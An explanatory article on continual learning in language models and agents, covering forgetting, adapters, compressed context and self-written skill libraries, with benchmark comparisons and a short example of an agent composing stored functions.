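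In October 2025, 23 researchers met for a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by the organisers Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises a talk by Joost van de Weijer, who found catastrophic forgetting in image generators even after updates that changed the weights only slightly. The seminar's working groups added that forgetting is hard to see in a large model, because broad tests can take more resources than the update itself and still cover only some of the model's abilities, so the loss of untested skills may go unnoticed.

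Lampinen accepts that some interference remains, so the disagreement is about how much it matters. Timm Hess's talk at the seminar supports Lampinen's wider point that preventing forgetting is not enough. In Hess's preliminary results, apart from any forgetting, a model trained on a sequence fell behind a jointly trained one because it never saw all the data together.

### Where a language model can store what it learns

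A language-model agent consists of a model and a program around it, called a harness, which gives the model tools, files and saved notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes their learning with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ are the model's weights, $s_n$ is everything the agent keeps outside them, $e_n$ is its latest experience, and $U_n$ is the rule that updates both. If the weights stay frozen, new learning cannot overwrite them, but the agent can still lose, corrupt or fail to use what it stores in $s_n$.

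A model can use knowledge stored in its weights on every later task without searching for it, but each weight update risks interfering with what it learned earlier. A developer can move knowledge from the context into the weights by distillation, which trains the model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context.

A developer can also keep a library of **adapters**, the small add-on weights that Meng and colleagues reused across tasks. In the common low-rank form, each adapter is a product of two thin matrices, and the library changes a weight matrix $W$ to

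$$W' = W + \sum_i \alpha_i B_i A_i$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A router chooses the shares $\alpha_i$ for each input and often picks a single adapter. Merging fixes the shares once, producing one model that needs no routing. Like ELLA, both methods add solutions together. Two adapters that work well separately may interfere when added, because each was trained without the other.

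Khadangi (2026), in *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns*, writes that adapters still accumulate interference over long streams of data, and that the router often limits performance in models that activate only some of their parts. Khadangi instead built routing, a memory and replay into the model. On a stream of web text, encyclopedia articles and maths problems, this model forgot much less than several standard designs. Removing the memory sometimes improved the final scores but caused the largest increase in forgetting.

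An agent can also save **text**, such as notes on what went wrong, and search its notes or other documents when a new task arrives. Text is easy to inspect and correct, but the model has to reread it each time, and only a limited amount fits in the context.

**Compressed context** saves some of that room. As a model reads, it computes internal values for each token and uses them to process later tokens. A method called Cartridges trains a short block of these values to stand in for a large collection of text. In one test, it used a block the size of 2,048 tokens for up to 37 million tokens of company reports. Infinite Faculty describes research in which compressed blocks from different collections could sometimes be used together.

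Finally, an agent can keep a library of skills. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a reusable folder of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. They counted about two million skills in public collections.

### Eight methods and four kinds of change

Researchers usually test each of these approaches on its own benchmark, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on the same sequences, mostly using Qwen3-8B.

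GEPA and ACE changed only the prompt. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, while ACE adds to and edits a playbook of advice. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT used supervised training, and SDFT also pulls the model towards its own earlier predictions. GRPO and SDPO learned from scored answers. GRPO rewards answers that beat the others in their group, and SDPO trains the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. The last two methods were Cartridges and In-place TTT, which adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

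| What changed | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Tool use, then finance questions, then biology questions | SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO learned some new facts and kept the old ones | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
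| A slow trend | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 0.62 on future years; Cartridges stayed at 0.55 to 0.58 | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of up to ten linked actions in Gmail | ACE and fine-tuning both beat no learning at every length | Success fell towards zero on the longest chains |

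The researchers conclude that different kinds of change call for different ways of updating, which makes sense given the mechanisms involved. Keeping a model close to its earlier predictions helps when the old knowledge is still right but hinders when a fact has changed. GEPA can write a new fact into the prompt at once, but its next rewrite can delete something useful, so knowledge stored as text can be forgotten too.

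The evidence for individual rows is weaker. Each task in the task sequence had its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Some of the measured forgetting may therefore come from a prompt that tells the model to put a number in a box when the next task requires a letter between tags. The facts test used 50 changed and 50 unchanged facts per stage, and GRPO's average gain was only 1.6 points. In the share-price test, fewer future years remain as training goes on, so the last scores may be based on as few as 50 filings.

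An appendix also weakens the result about facts. The researchers repeated the test after removing formatting-only changes, and they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then preserved the unchanged facts but learned almost none of the new ones. SDPO and GRPO both ended at about 0.22 on the changed facts, and SDPO started from 0.17 before training. Reinforcement learning still looks best for updating facts, but the damage that self-distillation seemed to cause came largely from noisy data.

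On three-step chains in Gmail, the playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-weight model's success rate from 0% to 40.0%. Because the two methods used different models, these results do not show whether prompts or weights work better.

### From a solved task to a stored function

Many code-skill libraries follow the design of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. According to *SoK* (2026), Voyager writes a skill as code, checks that the code works in the game, and stores it under a plain-language description. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop on office work such as reading PDFs and checking spreadsheets.

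1. The agent's first task is to compare a supplier's PDF invoices with a spreadsheet of orders. It has no skills, so it writes a script from scratch. The checker reports that some rows did not match because the two files write dates differently.
2. The agent writes a patch to its library. The patch adds a function, `read_table`, which turns either kind of file into a list of rows with dates in one format. A text file explains when to use it.
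3. The second task compares a hospital's stock list with its delivery notes. The agent reads the description, calls `read_table` on both files, and writes a new function, `find_missing`, which it also stores.
4. A later task asks for the total price of all the goods that a shop ordered but did not receive. The agent writes:

```python
orders = read_table("orders.xlsx")
deliveries = read_table("deliveries.pdf")
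missing = find_missing(orders, deliveries)
total = sum(row["price"] for row in missing)
```

The agent composes stored functions by passing the output of one to the next, without retraining anything. In SkillFlow, a patch can also rewrite or delete old files, so the agent can correct a function that turns out to be wrong.

### Whether self-written skills help later tasks

SkillFlow has 166 tasks in 20 families. The tasks in a family follow the same workflow in different domains, and the agent starts each family with an empty library. Zhao and colleagues compared eleven models with and without the loop. Six improved, one did not change and four got worse, for an average gain of about 1.8 points. Four of the changes were only a single task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 118 tasks with the loop and 104 without it, and kept only about one skill per family. Qwen-Coder-Next stored more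 than five per family but used them on only 12% of tasks.

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) used the same tasks to test a memory that the agent improves over time. One of four models clearly benefited, gaining 10.2 points, while the others gained 2.0, 0.3 and 0.0.

Two other tests compared skills written by agents with skills written by humans. Li and colleagues gave agents 87 tasks with deterministic checks. In one condition, the agent wrote its own skills before attempting the task, so it drew on what the model already knew, not on experience. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills from one example of a task, then tested them on other examples of the same task. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

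| Test and agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Li and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues, average for each of four ways of writing skills | 10.2 | 27.3 to 31.1 | 74.5 |

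Li and colleagues found three reasons for the losses: agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence. Zhong and colleagues chose tasks that agents mostly fail without a skill and can solve with one, which partly explains their large gaps. In their study, the skills that agents wrote themselves worked about as well on new examples as on the original one, so the problem was missing knowledge about the task rather than overfitting to one example.

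Agents also revised their skills over four rounds on office tasks. Accuracy grew steadily when an expert teacher answered questions. When the agents had only their own attempts to learn from, accuracy rose once and then fell sharply.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a skill library to a record of past tasks did not raise the average score. It tested two models on sequences of 100 tasks in law, finance and healthcare. Agents that started fresh on each task scored 0.469 on average, agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context scored 0.585, and agents that could also write skills scored 0.582. The library helped with tasks that need an exact answer but tended to hurt on open-ended ones.

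Some of the gain may not come from transferable skill. On healthcare questions with short exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without a library. Part of that rise could come from feedback showing which form of answer the grader accepts. The comparison might also change on longer streams, where the full record would no longer fit in the context.

Better evidence that reuse helps on different tasks comes from robots. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) had agents write programs to control a real robot on eight new tasks, with or without a library of simple skills from earlier tasks. The average success rate was 40.0% with the library and 21.3% without. Five tasks improved, two of them by 50 points, and none got worse. All the changes were multiples of ten points, so each of the two 10-point gains may be a single extra success.

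High scores on long sequences of work are still rare. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks. These figures make the system look weaker than it is, because an agent with a 0.75 chance of passing each level it reached would pass only about 46% of all levels and finish about 24% of the tasks. The scores also don't separate failure to learn from difficulty, since an agent may fail a level that no earlier experience would have helped it pass.

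### What happens as the library grows

A growing skill library gives an agent more to reuse but can also make the right skill harder to pick. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reproduces a controlled test of how often an agent picks the right skill from a flat list. Accuracy was 96% to 98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. Organising skills into a hierarchy, or writing instructions that distinguish similar ones, delayed the decline.

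Agents can also fail to use any skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) placed one correct skill among up to 29 random ones. Performance dropped when the library grew from one skill to ten and changed little after that. In most failed runs, the agent opened no skill, so ranking the skills better would not have fixed the failure. Li and colleagues found that agents usually did open the human-written skills for a task, but each task came with its own small set.

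Loading every skill into the context avoids having to choose among them, but token use grows quickly with the size of the library. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), the average task used 1.93 million tokens with all 500 skills loaded and 5.84 million with 2,000. Retrieving a few relevant skills kept the average between 1.1 and 1.4 million. Loading everything scored slightly higher with 200 skills, but retrieval that followed the dependencies between skills scored higher with larger libraries. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) tested retrieval over 16,129 public skills in *SkillRet* and concluded that the problem is far from solved.

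Old skills also decay. A script stops working when a website changes its layout, and a note about a tax rate becomes wrong when the rate changes. *SkillOps* (2026) therefore separately tests libraries in which the share of damaged skills rises with size and libraries in which it stays at half. *SELM* (2026) tracks each skill's past reliability and usefulness and removes skills that do not help. It outperformed other methods in most settings on four benchmarks. The survey of agentic skills that describes Voyager calls the build-up of poor entries "skill debt", by analogy with the shortcuts that make old software hard to maintain.

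### Whether stored skills combine

Functions written in code are much easier to combine than neural modules. A neural dog detector may produce output that a counting module cannot use, whereas the description of `read_table` specifies exactly what the function returns. A language model can also propose a sensible combination after reading a few descriptions, while a modular network may have to train and test many paths.

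Most self-written skills, however, contain only instructions, not code. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, this was true of at least 98.9% of them, while a third of the human-written skills included scripts. Instructions have no fixed output that another skill can take as input, so the model has to interpret the skills together each time it combines them, and their instructions can contradict each other.

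There is little evidence that agents combine skills. *SkillDAG* (2026) found that choosing skills by their similarity to the task leaves out some that others depend on and adds some that interfere. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns that the effect of a skill library is not the sum of the effects of its skills. Li and colleagues found that sets of up to three focused skills worked better than larger ones. When robot agents in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) could use up to three relevant skills for a task instead of one, three of the four agents succeeded more often on the first attempt. The agents also had more skills available, so the improvement may not come from combining knowledge across tasks. These tests do not isolate the case in the invoice example, where the agent learns two functions on different tasks and needs both, in sequence, for a third.

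Changing a shared function carries the same risk as changing a shared neural module. If the agent edits `read_table` to return prices as text for one task, the sum in the later task fails. But the agent can keep the old version and rerun its earlier tasks to check that they still work. These checks are much like replay, and they take more computation as more tasks depend on the function.

Skill libraries also lack a good way to consolidate many specific experiences into a few general skills. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4o stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but reused them less often, apparently because it kept a separate skill for each narrow case. An agent could in principle merge such skills into one function, and could also train its weights on what it has learned.

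Kanan and colleagues recommend the second route. They propose that a model adapt quickly through its context and periodically distil what it has learned into its weights, which would limit the computation needed to process an ever-growing context. They also call for more efficient ways to measure forgetting, for studies of when scale alone is enough to prevent it, and for benchmarks based on uses such as personalisation and self-improvement, with realistic limits on compute.

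Lampinen considers a similar combination of notes, retrieval and distillation, and thinks it may be enough as models become cheaper to update. But he also suggests that the real obstacle may be the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights. Human memory systems overlap, and changes in the brain last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has nothing comparable between its temporary context and its rarely updated weights, so a lesson learned in context lasts only if it is deliberately transferred to the weights without being lost.
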